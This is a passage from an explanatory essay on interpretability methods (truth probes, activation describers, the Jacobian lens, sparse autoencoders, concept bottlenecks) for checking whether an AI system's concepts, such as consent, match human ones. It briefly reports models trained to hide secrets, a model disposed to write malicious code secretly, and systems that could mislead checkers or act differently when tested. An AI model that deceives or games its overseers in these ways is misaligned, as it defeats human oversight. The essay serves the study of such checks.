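Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that truth is not the only thing that satisfies these conditions, because any yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy them perfectly. For example, suppose half of the questions end with the word "banana" and the rest with "shed". A probe could score p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every "banana" question, and the reverse for every "shed" question. Its loss would be zero, although its scores would not indicate whether any statement is true.

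When Farquhar and colleagues added such words at random, the method did find the words instead of the answers. When they added the opinion of a fictional character, it tended to find the character's opinion. They concluded that methods like this find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. That is a serious problem for the vault, because what people believe may well be more prominent than what is true.

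Mallen and colleagues' results support the objection. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54 per cent of the gap when they trained it on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 per cent when they trained it on everything, as its inventors had intended. It was also sensitive to wording. For one model, varying the style of the prompts reduced the gap it recovered from 67 per cent to about zero, while the best method that used labels fell only from 87 to 83 per cent. Ending every prompt with a question about whether the statement was factually correct brought contrast-consistent search back up to 52 per cent, presumably because this made truth more prominent.

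Training probes with labels, as a defender might propose in response, has problems too. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes trained on plain statements did badly on simple negations of those statements. A probe that had found truth should have no trouble with "Paris is not the capital of France". Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out that many other properties coincide with truth in a typical set of examples, such as being commonly said.

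They left open whether language models have beliefs. A model might well keep track of what is true, because doing so could help it predict text. They argued only that accuracy on a test set doesn't establish that a probe has found a belief. In later work, they proposed that a representation of belief should also be coherent, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does. The last condition matters because a probe can read information that the model never uses.

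More capable models seem to do better on the first of these tests. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that not every model has a consistent direction for truth, but that the direction is clearer in more capable models, particularly where negation is involved. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on logically altered statements and on question answering. These results address much of the complaint about negation, but not the complaint about coincidence, because people already agree on the answers to the questions in such tests.

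### Learning from an evaluator who makes mistakes

Another approach is to tell the system how its evaluators go wrong. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, taught a language model to judge whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. They sometimes rewarded it for accepting wrong answers, but each prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. When tested with a description of an evaluator who was not at all suggestible, the model accepted 21.6 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained without the descriptions. Three of the nine training runs did not produce this improvement. The experimenters could describe the evaluator's weakness because they had chosen it, but nobody can list the kinds of tampering that would fool everyone.

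Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, worked out when mistaken ratings are enough to recover what a person values. They describe each case by a list of features. Let *a*ᵢ be the strength with which feature *i* is actually present, *b*ᵢ the strength with which the evaluator believes it to be present, and *r*ᵢ how much she values it. Then

true value = Σ *a*ᵢ *r*ᵢ

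rating = Σ *b*ᵢ *r*ᵢ

The learner is given the ratings and, for now, every *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ. It has to infer the true values, including those of cases that nobody has rated. It can always do this if the rated cases are varied enough, meaning that the actual features of every possible case are a weighted sum of the believed features of the rated cases. The same weighted sum of the ratings then gives that case's true value.

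The example of choice and force has two features, "she said yes" and "someone deceived her". Suppose the evaluator values a yes at 2 and deception at −5. If she rates only free yeses, with believed features (1, 0), and refusals, with (0, 0), her ratings are 2 and 0, which fit any value for deception, including a positive one. Adding a single deceived yes that she recognises as deceived, with believed features (1, 1) and a rating of −3, shows that she values deception at −5. The learner can then work out the value of a yes that involved twice as much deception, because (1, 2) is twice (1, 1) minus (1, 0), and 2 × (−3) − 2 = −8.

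Suppose she also rates a sale in which the roofer lied and she didn't notice. The actual features are (1, 1), but she believes they are (1, 0), so she gives it a 2. A learner that treated the 2 as her rating of the actual features would conclude that successful deception does no harm. A learner that accounts for her belief treats the 2 as a rating of a free yes, and still values the sale at −3. So the evaluator doesn't have to notice every deception, if she notices some and the learner can identify the ones she missed.

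In practice, nobody can write down all the features people care about, so Lang and Forré propose using a capable network's activations instead. This works if some linear map would convert both the network's representation of each case into the human features and its representation of the evaluator's beliefs into her actual beliefs. The map has to exist, but nobody has to find it, because the learner can fit the ratings to the activations directly.

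But the activations must then meet the condition on variety. If possible cases vary in all 4,096 dimensions of a network's activations, at least 4,096 suitably different rated cases are needed. Lang and Forré also assume that the value of a case is a simple sum over its features. If someone values a yes only when nobody has deceived her, that combination would need its own feature.

They regard the representation of the evaluator's beliefs as the most speculative part of the proposal. Their suggestions include instructing the network to think like a typical human evaluator and using an earlier, less capable version of it. They acknowledge that a network may imitate someone in its answers without changing its internal representations to match. The Bob experiments are a reason to take this possibility seriously, because the models still represented the correct answer while answering as Bob.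 That helps a checker with a probe, but it means that an attempt to read an evaluator's mistaken beliefs from the activations would fail.

The condition also fails for any kind of manipulation that no evaluator recognises. It would never appear among the believed features, so the ratings wouldn't show how much people object to it. The ratings could still cover it if the network represented subtle manipulation along the same direction as the crude lies that people catch. A checker can test this by training a probe on crude lies and seeing whether it responds to subtler kinds of manipulation that experts recognise but ordinary evaluators miss.

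## The view that a system can explain its concepts in words

A probe detects only the concept that its maker trained it to detect, so a checker who has never thought of manipulation won't build a probe for it. An explanation in words might mention manipulation even if the checker didn't ask about it. Language models make this look feasible because they learned from human writing and already use words like "choice", "pressure" and "lie" much as people do. On this view, the checker can leave the translation between concept spaces to a model.

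To check a system's concepts, researchers can question the system directly or train a second model to describe its activations. They can also teach people one of the system's concepts and test whether those people apply it as the system does, which may not require words.

### Questioning the system

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that researchers use language models as teachers. In "agentic interpretability", a model holds a long conversation with a user, tracks what she knows and what confuses her, and adapts its explanations to her. She gradually learns to anticipate how the model behaves.

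A language model asked what counts as a choice will probably give a sensible answer about agreeing freely, without deceit or pressure. But it learned that answer from what people have written about choice, and may sort cases quite differently when it acts. Models sometimes define a concept correctly and then misapply it. Kim and colleagues concede that models have little insight into their own behaviour, and compare them to native speakers, who speak fluently but struggle to teach the rules they follow.

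They therefore propose a test that doesn't take the explanation on trust. Let *f* be a function that gives the system's verdict on an input *x* and an output *y*:

*c* = *f*(*x*, *y*)

For instance, *c* might record whether the model would rate *y* as a good response to *x*. A person discusses the concept with the model, then predicts its rating for each of several new examples. Suppose its explanation is that it likes flowery language. If this helps her predict the ratings, she has learned something true about the model. The paper proposes this test but does not run it.

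If the system's own judgments are unavailable, Kim and colleagues would measure whether the person improves at a task, such as winning chess games. This is weaker evidence, because the person can improve without learning the system's concept.

Such experiments are expensive and hard to repeat, since each person's replies change the course of the conversation. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of people during development. That seems risky for checking concepts, because two language models may share a misunderstanding that a person would not have.

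The method also relies on the system's cooperation. Kim and colleagues accept that a conversation could miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and they consider methods that inspect a model's internals better suited to high-stakes uses. They also suggest combining the two by questioning a model while altering its internals, so that a deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with whatever the alterations revealed.

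### Training a model to describe activations

A second model can answer questions about the system's activations, so that the checker doesn't have to rely on the system's own account. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made such describers by giving copies of a language model further training. The describer receives a question as ordinary text, along with a row of placeholders, one for each activation. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation from the system to the describer's own:

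*h′* = *h* + |*h*| × *v* / |*v*|

Here *h* is the describer's activation, *v* is the system's, and the bars stand for length. The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h*. If *v* is (3, 4), which has length 5, and *h* has length 10, the researchers add (6, 8). This rescaling gives activations from different layers a comparable strength, even though their original sizes can differ greatly.

The describer trained on about a million examples of three kinds:

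- The system converses under an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the describer answers questions about the instruction or the system's tone.
- The system reads a text, and the describer answers a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true.
- The system reads an ordinary passage, and the describer predicts up to 20 words or word fragments that come just before or after the part whose activations it receives.

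Examples of the last kind don't need labels, so researchers can produce as many as they like. But the correct answers in the yes-or-no examples are human labels, so this training can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator.

Karvonen and colleagues scored the describers against known facts, using models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Each of 20 models hinted to users at a secret word without saying it. The describer named the word from the activations 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the models. Other models followed a coded instruction without revealing it, and the describer scored 59 per cent on these, compared with 52. Its skill carried over to these altered models even though it had never trained on activations from any of them.

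A success rate of 21 per cent is impressive when the answer could be almost any word. But Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the describer is often wrong, and that it answers even when its confidence is low because they did not train it to express uncertainty. A checker could use its answers to decide what to investigate, but could not treat them as findings.

### Whose knowledge a description contains

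A describer is a language model with its own knowledge. Given activations from a sentence about Japan, it may recognise the country and name the currency from memory, even if the system did not represent the currency. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how far this explains the success of earlier describers.

Li and colleagues began with factual questions that other researchers had used to evaluate describers. A describer trained to answer questions about activations got 64 per cent right on average with one model and 61 per cent with another. Given only the original text, the same models scored 64 and 68 per cent. Li and colleagues also trained a network to reconstruct the text from the activations. On most of the questions, answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as using the describer.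 A good score on these questions therefore doesn't show that a describer has found anything beyond the words the system was reading.

A fairer test requires facts that the system has learned but the describer hasn't. Li and colleagues trained models on biographies of invented people, then asked the describer about them. When each person's attributes fitted their name, so that the name gave a clue to the country of origin, the describer named the right country 72 per cent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy fell to 3 per cent, and its answers fitted the original attributes better than the ones the system had learned. When both the people and their attributes were pure fantasy, it answered every question wrong.

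The researchers then ran the reverse test, training the describer on facts about the fantasy people and giving it activations from a model that had never been trained on them. A faithful describer would have found no facts about these people in the activations, but this one gave the "right" answer 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the question. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, since each question had few possible answers.

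This could defeat the purpose of a check on choice and force. Suppose the system treats every yes as a choice, while the describer has the ordinary human concept. The checker gives the describer the system's activations from the roofer's fraudulent sale, and the describer replies that the customer had no real choice. That is true of the sale, but the system treats the customer's yes as a choice, so the description hides the mismatch the checker was looking for.

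Karvonen and colleagues repeated the experiment with shuffled biographies, using describers with more varied training. On the openly available models, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent for an untrained describer to about 14 per cent, and on Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35 per cent. The describers had never learned these facts, so some of the information must have come from the activations. Karvonen and colleagues add that even a perfect describer might not score very high, because the systems held the facts weakly. The systems answered over 80 per cent of open questions about the invented people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.

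That answers the strongest form of the objection, but a checker still can't tell which parts of a given description come from the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text reconstruction as an obstacle to evaluating describers, and reports faults in the training data. Its remedies include better example conversations, text that the system itself wrote, and activations from several layers together. Li and colleagues suggest a control that would help more directly, in which the checker finds inputs to which the system and the describer would respond differently, then sees whether the describer's answer changes when it receives the system's activations. The checker would first have to think of suitable inputs, such as a sale obtained by a lie.

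### Reading words without a describer

In July 2026, researchers described a way to get words out of activations without a second language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates what an activation tends to make a model say. The researchers calculate how a small change in an activation *h* at one layer would alter the final layer, both at that point in the text and later, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

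*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

Multiplying *h* by the table *J* estimates the activation's usual effect on the final layer. The model's own output table *W* then turns this estimate into a score for each word in its vocabulary:

scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*))

Here norm adjusts the scale of the numbers, and softmax turns them into positive scores that add up to 1. The highest-scoring words form a short list of those the activation makes the model more likely to use. The calculation uses only the model's weights and the sample prompts, so no describer can add its own knowledge.

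When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens produced "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a model disposed to write malicious code, it produced "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests it produced "fake" and "fictional". Removing the corresponding representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before, so these words named something that affected the model's decisions.

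A training experiment provides further evidence that what a model is disposed to say about a situation and how it acts in that situation depend partly on the same representations. Researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in conversations that nobody interrupted, and removing the new representations largely undid the improvement.

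A checker could use the lens on the fraudulent roof sale and see whether "tricked" appears, then remove that representation and see whether the system's decision changes. But if "tricked" didn't appear, that would be only weak evidence that the system lacks the concept. In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the vocabulary, so it would probably render a concept like *jeong* as a few related words. Most of the model's features also lie outside the part of the activations that the lens describes. When that part was suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and drew many routine inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to the way people have access to a plan to go shopping but not to the brain processes that adjust their posture. A concept that a system applies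 automatically might therefore never appear among the words the lens produces.

### Teaching grandmasters a machine's concepts

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and cannot use language to explain its concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still read many human chess concepts from its activations, although it had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has but people lack, and tried to teach them to four of the world's top grandmasters.

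To choose a move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. The researchers took the line of play it preferred and another that it judged worse, and recorded the activations *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ at each step *t*. They then looked for a direction *v* that scored the preferred line at least as high throughout:

minimise |*v*|₁ subject to *v*·*z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ₜ for every *t*

Here |*v*|₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in *v*. Keeping it small makes most of the numbers zero, which removes irrelevant information from the concept. The program also has to rule out the trivial solution, in which all of them are zero. Suppose two steps of the preferred line have activations (2, 5) and (3, 6), and the same steps of the worse line have (2, 1) and (3, 2). The direction (0, 1) separates the lines using only the second number. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery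 and transfer in AlphaZero*, the later journal version of the study, explains that the method can also compare the preferred line with several worse ones, which makes *v* less likely to mix different concepts.

To test whether each direction found in this way could be taught, the researchers showed positions that exemplified it to another AI agent that did not know the concept. They kept the direction only if this helped the agent play such positions. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the directions. A novelty test, which compared AlphaZero's games with human ones, removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, so about 17 out of 1,000 directions would survive both tests. Many of the rejected directions were probably meaningless, but the first test would also have removed any real concept that is hard to learn from examples.

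In one of the surviving positions, most players would continue their attack by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen and regroups on the other side of the board. The journal version describes the idea roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warns that such concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them. The researchers therefore taught with puzzles instead of verbal explanations. Each grandmaster first solved a set without help, then studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that used the same concepts, and finally solved a new set. The scores are the percentage of puzzles solved:

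| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 33 | 58 |
| 3 | 25 | 42 |
| 4 | 38 | 44 |

All four improved, but each set contained only 12 to 16 puzzles, and the fourth grandmaster's gain was a single puzzle. The percentages correspond to 13 of 52 puzzles solved before teaching and 24 of 52 afterwards, so four of the best players in the world together still missed more than half. Comparing the same players before and after teaching can't show how much they would have gained from practice alone.

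Still, Schut and colleagues carried out a version of the test that Kim and colleagues later proposed for language models. The grandmasters had to apply what they had learned to new positions, and their answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's choices. One correct answer is weak evidence that a player has acquired the concept, because a strong player can sometimes find the same move for a different reason. Success across many positions that need the same unfamiliar idea would be much better evidence.

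### When the explanation needs explaining

Explanations in words lead to a regress. Suppose a system says that a person had a choice if she agreed freely. If the checker asks what "freely" means and the system answers "without pressure", the checker then has to ask what counts as pressure. Each answer contains more words that the system may use differently than people do. Quine's linguist and Loosemore's critic face the same difficulty. A describer adds another step, because its words have to match both the human meanings and the system's activations.

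A prediction test can stop the regress. If a person can predict the system's verdicts on new cases after hearing its explanation, the explanation has taught her how the system applies the concept to cases of that kind. It doesn't matter what the individual words mean to the system, or whether it used words at all.

Whether the test works depends heavily on the cases. Suppose the system counts every yes as a choice, and five of the test's 100 cases involve a yes obtained by manipulation. Someone who has heard no explanation will use her own concept and predict 95 verdicts correctly. If the system tells her that a choice means agreeing freely, she will also get 95, so a misleading explanation looks successful. If it tells her that any yes counts, she will get all 100. When half of the cases involve manipulation, the scores are 50, 50 and 100, and the difference is obvious.

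The checker therefore needs a comparison group that has heard no explanation, and many test cases where the system's concept might differ from the human one. Someone other than the system should choose these cases, because the system could leave out the ones that would reveal a difference.

The verdicts must also come from what the system does. If the checker asks it whether each customer had a choice, she may learn only that it talks consistently. She should check whether it goes ahead with a plan that its rule against forcing people ought to stop. This is easy in chess, where the verdict is a move and both players see the same board. For the roof sale, the person and the system should both work from the original transcript, since a summary by the system would bring back the question of what its words mean. None of this helps much against a system that recognises the test and behaves differently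 during it.

Passing the test shows that a person understands the system's concept, which may still differ from the human one. The person who got all 100 cases right had learned that the system ignores manipulation. She can now compare its concept with her own without knowing anything else about the network. Kim and colleagues describe a suitable technique, in which researchers add a new word to a model's vocabulary for one of its own concepts, such as "machine good" for whatever the model treats as a good answer. A separate word for the system's concept of "choice" would at least stop people from assuming that it matches their own.

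## The view that the whole concept space must be made legible

Supporters of full interpretation want the whole concept space to be legible, so that someone could read off every concept the system uses and what each contributes to its decisions. They think predicting how a system applies a concept such as "choice" is too little to rely on, because a person may be able to do that while knowing nothing else about the system.

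One reason for this view is that concepts depend on each other. Whether a sale counts as the buyer's choice depends on what counts as a lie, and that depends on what the seller believed. A system could have the same rule as humans, that a lie invalidates consent, and still misjudge a sale because it doesn't count a half-truth as a lie. The checker then has to examine "lie", then "belief", with no obvious place to stop.

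The danger may also come from a concept that nobody thought to check. A system's concepts of choice, force and deception might all match the human ones while its decisions also depend on how likely the customer is to complain. Testing those three concepts wouldn't reveal this. Even a list of a hundred matched concepts wouldn't show how much of the system's behaviour depends on anything not on the list. With a complete inventory of the system's concepts, the checker could add up what the matched ones contribute and see how much was left over.

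### A gap that disturbs the known concepts

In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a human list of concepts lacks an important one. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by her distances to the North Pole and the South Pole. On the surface, moving closer to one pole takes her further from the other. If she dives into the ocean, she can get closer to both at once. Because she has no concept of depth, she can't reconcile the two distances.

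Parisini and colleagues call a concept like depth "frustrating", a term from the physics of magnets. The test for frustration gives each pair among three concepts a plus if they rise together and a minus if one rises as the other falls, then multiplies the three signs. Both distances shrink as depth grows, and each distance shrinks as the other grows, so all three signs are minus. The product is negative, so depth frustrates the other two.

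Deceit could do the same to a list of concepts about sales. People who agree to a sale are mostly satisfied with it later, so "agreed" and "satisfied" have a plus between them. Deceit makes people more likely to agree but less likely to be satisfied, and the product of plus, plus and minus is negative. These relationships are logically compatible, although Parisini and colleagues describe frustration as a contradiction. Agreement and satisfaction can go together in most sales even though deceit leads some people to agree to sales that don't satisfy them.

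To look for frustration in a network, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. They train a model to recognise the known concepts from the network's activations, which gives a direction *q* for each.
2. They train a sparse autoencoder on the same activations, which gives a large set of directions *d* that nobody has named.
3. They train an ordinary classifier on the task, such as telling two kinds of bird apart, and calculate how its prediction responds to small changes in the activations.
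4. They compare the directions, counting only differences that affect the prediction.

The similarity of two directions *u* and *v* is

sim(*u*, *v*) = *u*ᵀ*F v* / √(*u*ᵀ*F u* × *v*ᵀ*F v*), where *F* = average of *p*(1 − *p*) *g g*ᵀ

Here *p* is the classifier's probability for a case, and *g* is the direction in the activations that would raise the classifier's score fastest. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) gives borderline cases the most weight. An unnamed direction *d* frustrates two known concepts if sim(*q*₁, *q*₂) has the opposite sign to sim(*q*₁, *d*) × sim(*q*₂, *d*). The pair's frustration score is the largest such product in absolute value, or zero if no direction frustrates them.

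In 50 simulations of the traveller's problem, the average score was 0.198 on a round Earth and 0.126 on a flat Earth, where depth has no effect on the other distances. When the researchers compared directions without weighting them by their effect on the prediction, the scores for the two worlds did not differ reliably.

They then tried two real tasks. One was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, using the concepts of positive sentiment, negative sentiment and sentiment intensity. Positive and negative sentiment oppose each other, but intensity rises with both. The other was to tell gulls from terns in 887 photographs, using the concepts of white upperparts, a gull-like shape and a solid wing pattern. For each task, they trained one model on the first two concepts and another on all three.

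| Task | Concepts supplied | Frustration between the first two | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarcasm | 2 | 0.045 | 72.8 |
| Sarcasm | 3 | 0.005 | 80.5 |
| Gulls and terns | 2 | 0.068 | 63.9 |
| Gulls and terns | 3 | 0.006 | 75.5 |

The falls in frustration are only just statistically significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.0488 for both), and the gains in accuracy are not (*p* = 0.058 and 0.097). The researchers also chose the missing concept in advance, knowing that it would frustrate the other two. They showed that frustration falls when someone adds the right concept, but not that anyone could use the score to find a concept they hadn't thought of.

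The formula also can't detect a missing concept, however important, when the prediction depends on only one direction in the activations. Each concept then pushes the prediction up or down, so two concepts have a similarity of +1 if they push the same way and −1 if they push opposite ways. Any three concepts include either no opposed pairs or two, so the product of the signs is never negative and there is no frustration. In another of the paper's experiments, on artificial data, the best possible predictor depends on only one direction. The frustration measured there must come from imperfections in the trained classifier, which may be why the average score was only 0.037 even in the data designed to produce frustration.

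These results give some support to full interpretation, because adding the third concept changed how the models represented the first two. A checker who studied sentiment without intensity would have studied something slightly different. But the results also support the opposing view, because examining two known concepts revealed signs of a gap without anyone having to name the 300 unnamed directions or list everything the network represents. The method can't certify that a list of concepts is complete, because a missing concept causes no frustration if it is unrelated to the known ones or fits in with them.

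### Taking a trained network apart

The unnamed directions came from a sparse autoencoder, which is also a natural tool for anyone who wants a full inventory of a trained network. For an activation *a*, it computes a strength *s*ⱼ for each item *d*ⱼ in its dictionary and tries to rebuild the activation from them:

*s* = ReLU(*W a* + *b*)

*â* = Σ *s*ⱼ *d*ⱼ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *W*, *b* and the dictionary to minimise

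|*a* − *â*|² + λ Σ *s*ⱼ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises large strengths, so that most items are inactive in any one case. Researchers can then look at the inputs that activate an item and try to name it.

Describing a network in this way doesn't reduce its accuracy, because the autoencoder doesn't change the network. The inventory leaves out the reconstruction error, *a* − *â*. Parisini and colleagues add that a single item often still mixes several meanings.

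The same activations can support different inventories, which is a deeper difficulty. For example, a network's activations might consist of two numbers. The first is 3 if the customer says yes and 0 otherwise, and the second is 4 if the seller lies and 0 otherwise. An honest sale is (3, 0), a lie that doesn't lead to a sale is (0, 4), and a sale obtained by a lie is (3, 4). A dictionary with the items (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds all three perfectly, and people would name the items "yes" and "lie". The items' strengths add up to 3, 4 and 7 in the three cases, or 14 in total.

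Suppose the dictionary can have a third item, (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 like the others. The autoencoder can then write (3, 4) as 5 times this item alone, so the total falls to 12 and training will favour this solution. Each kind of case now has its own item, which people would name "honest sale", "rejected lie" and "successful lie", but there is no longer an item for lying in general. A checker looking for one might find "rejected lie", test it on lies that customers turned down, and conclude she had found the network's concept of deception. If she then removed it to see what it did, the network would still respond to every successful lie.

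Real autoencoders also vary when their size stays the same. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) cite recent experiments in which autoencoders trained from different random starting points produced different sets of features. They also report that random baselines did as well as fully trained autoencoders on tests of finding concepts and editing a network's behaviour. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which is developing an alternative to such methods, so they have a stake in this criticism. But the example of the lies suggests that better training alone wouldn't remove the problem.

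If the decomposition isn't unique, a "full ontology" has to mean something other than the list of items in one dictionary. It might mean everything the network can distinguish and use. The two dictionaries in the example would then agree, because checking "rejected lie" and "successful lie" together shows whether the seller lied. A checker could train several autoencoders of different sizes and rely only on conclusions that hold in all of them. But she would no longer have a complete list to go through item by item, and the hope of such a list was much of the attraction of full interpretation.

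### Building the concepts in

Designers can avoid the search by making a network use concepts that people have chosen. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model, one such design, in 2020. It first scores each chosen concept, such as "has stripes" or "is metallic", then computes its answer from those scores alone. If the second stage is a weighted sum, anyone can see how much each concept contributed. A person can also correct a wrong score and see how the answer changes.

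Restricting a model to a list of concepts lowers its accuracy when the list lacks something the task needs. In Parisini and colleagues' artificial data, an unrestricted network was right about 94 per cent of the time. A bottleneck model given only some of the relevant concepts scored 78 per cent when the missing concepts were unrelated to the known ones, 72 per cent when they fitted with them, and 70 per cent when they frustrated them. Most of the loss came from leaving concepts out, and frustration made it slightly worse. Some designers let extra information bypass the bottleneck, which improves accuracy but adds a part that nobody can interpret.

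Information can also get through the bottleneck under another concept's name. Suppose a model gives "she agreed" a score of 0.97 when the yes was free and 0.93 when the seller lied. Both scores mean yes, so a checker who compares them with human labels will find no errors. But the second stage can compute

100 × (score − 0.95)

which is +2 for the free yeses and −2 for the others. The model's answer then depends on deception, although its explanation mentions only agreement. Researchers call this leakage. Here it happens to carry something the designer would want the model to consider, but it could just as easily carry the customer's age. Corrections also go wrong. Someone who changes the 0.93 to 1, meaning only to confirm that the customer agreed, moves the result from −2 to +5 and erases the evidence of the lie.

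Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, round every score to 0 or 1 before the second stage to remove the difference between, say, 0.97 and 0.93. They point out that bottleneck models have another fault, which rounding doesn't address. An ordinary neural network computes the scores, so a score for "has stripes" may depend on the background or on some texture that tends to accompany stripes. Users can't see what the named concept refers to.

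### Concepts with pictures attached

Colamonaco and colleagues' design makes this visible by passing every image through a set of learned examples, or prototypes. One network cuts the image into parts, such as a head or a patch of hair. Another compares each part with the prototypes and assigns each prototype a share *q*ⱼ, with the shares adding up to 1. Each prototype has its own probability *π*ⱼ of showing a given concept, and the part inherits a weighted average:

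P(concept | part) = Σ *q*ⱼ *π*ⱼ

If a part gets a share of 0.7 for a prototype that certainly shows grey hair and 0.3 for one that certainly doesn't, the probability of "grey hair" is 0.7, and the model rounds it to yes.

The prototypes and their concepts form a table that a person can read in full. If only two prototypes have the concept "red", the model classifies something as red if it looks enough like either one. A user who finds a wrong entry can relabel the prototype, delete it or add a new one, and each change affects every later decision that depends on it.

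The pictures would be useless if they left out anything in a prototype's internal representation. To prevent this, the model turns each prototype into a picture, turns the picture back into numbers, and uses only those numbers. Halfway through training, it replaces every prototype with the most similar part of a real training image, so that people have something recognisable to inspect.

Colamonaco and colleagues report accuracy similar to that of the best existing concept bottleneck models. That comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a designer loses by using a bottleneck at all. Their model also needs concept labels for its training images and a network that can divide images into useful parts.

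The table shows which prototypes each concept refers to, but a neural network still determines which prototype a new image resembles. A user might approve two photographs of grey hair, while the network compares new images with them mainly by brightness and so counts a white hat as grey hair. The table wouldn't show this mistake, because the mistake is in how the network measures resemblance. The method is also hard to apply to concepts such as consent, because a picture of someone signing a contract doesn't show whether anyone deceived her.

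### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

Madsen and colleagues applied the bottleneck idea to a language model with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B, and to a far longer list of concepts. Just before the model chooses a word, it splits its activation *h* into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

The part *k* is a weighted sum of vectors for named concepts and *u* is a weighted sum of vectors for concepts that the model formed without labels. The remainder, *ε*, belongs to neither. The score for each possible word *y* then splits in the same way, where *W*ᵧ is the model's output vector for that word:

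score(*y*) = *k*·*W*ᵧ + *u*·*W*ᵧ + *ε*·*W*ᵧ

This split is exact, so the model's developers can state what each named concept added to the score for a word. It also provides the required measurable remainder, which separate probes can't do.

To build the list, the researchers had a language model attach short descriptive tags to 44 million passages, which produced about 14 million different tags. A program sorted these into 80,000 clusters, a number the researchers chose after trying values from 100 to 100,000. They discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates until 33,732 labels remained. The researchers therefore fixed their inventory by choice, whereas an autoencoder's inventory depends on its size and starting point.

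A language model can invent a plausible name for a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. For each concept *c*, they collected the words *w* that are unusually common in passages with that label:

lift(*w*, *c*) = P(*w* | *c*) / P(*w*)

Nine people saw only these words for 100 concepts and tried to name what the words had in common. They judged the words to form a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of responses, to be borderline in 27 per cent, and to be incoherent in 17 per cent. Eight people then rated candidate names for 34 of the concepts from 1 to 5, without knowing where each name came from. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 and names written by other people averaged 3.50. Wrong names taken from related concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers chose them.

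This is good evidence that the naming method works, although the 34 concepts are only about a thousandth of the list. But the test compared names with words from labelled passages, not with anything inside Steerling-8B. To check the model itself, the researchers had a language model rate how well each concept's name fits the words that the concept's vector makes more likely. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, which suggests that most names fit fairly well, though some may fit poorly.

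The labels also describe what a passage is about, which often differs from what is true of the people in it. A legal article on consent and a transcript of a fraudulent sale might both deserve the label "informed consent", though nobody in the transcript gave it. A checker would still have to test whether the model distinguishes agreement given freely from agreement obtained by deception.

Leakage is a risk here too, because training to predict words can push extra information into the model's concept scores while the model relies on them. The researchers therefore often replaced the scores with the correct labels during the main training run. They phased this out in a second, shorter stage, since nobody will supply correct labels when the model is in use. They kept a penalty for overlap between the named concepts and the rest of the activation, but it doesn't directly prevent their own example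 of leakage, in which the score for "sport" also carries information about gender.

How much of the model can people actually read? Madsen and colleagues report a "concept contribution" of 0.876, calculated as

(|*k*·*W*ᵧ| + |*u*·*W*ᵧ|) / (|*k*·*W*ᵧ| + |*u*·*W*ᵧ| + |*ε*·*W*ᵧ|)

and averaged over many predictions. It is tempting to conclude that people can read 88 per cent of the model, but the figure includes the unnamed concepts, and the model has three times as many of those as named ones. The named concepts could contribute 0.8 or 0.1 and the total would be the same. For one word, the model uses at most 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed ones. The researchers could have raised the figure to 1 by removing *ε* altogether. They tried this in smaller models and kept *ε* because the loss in ability was too large.

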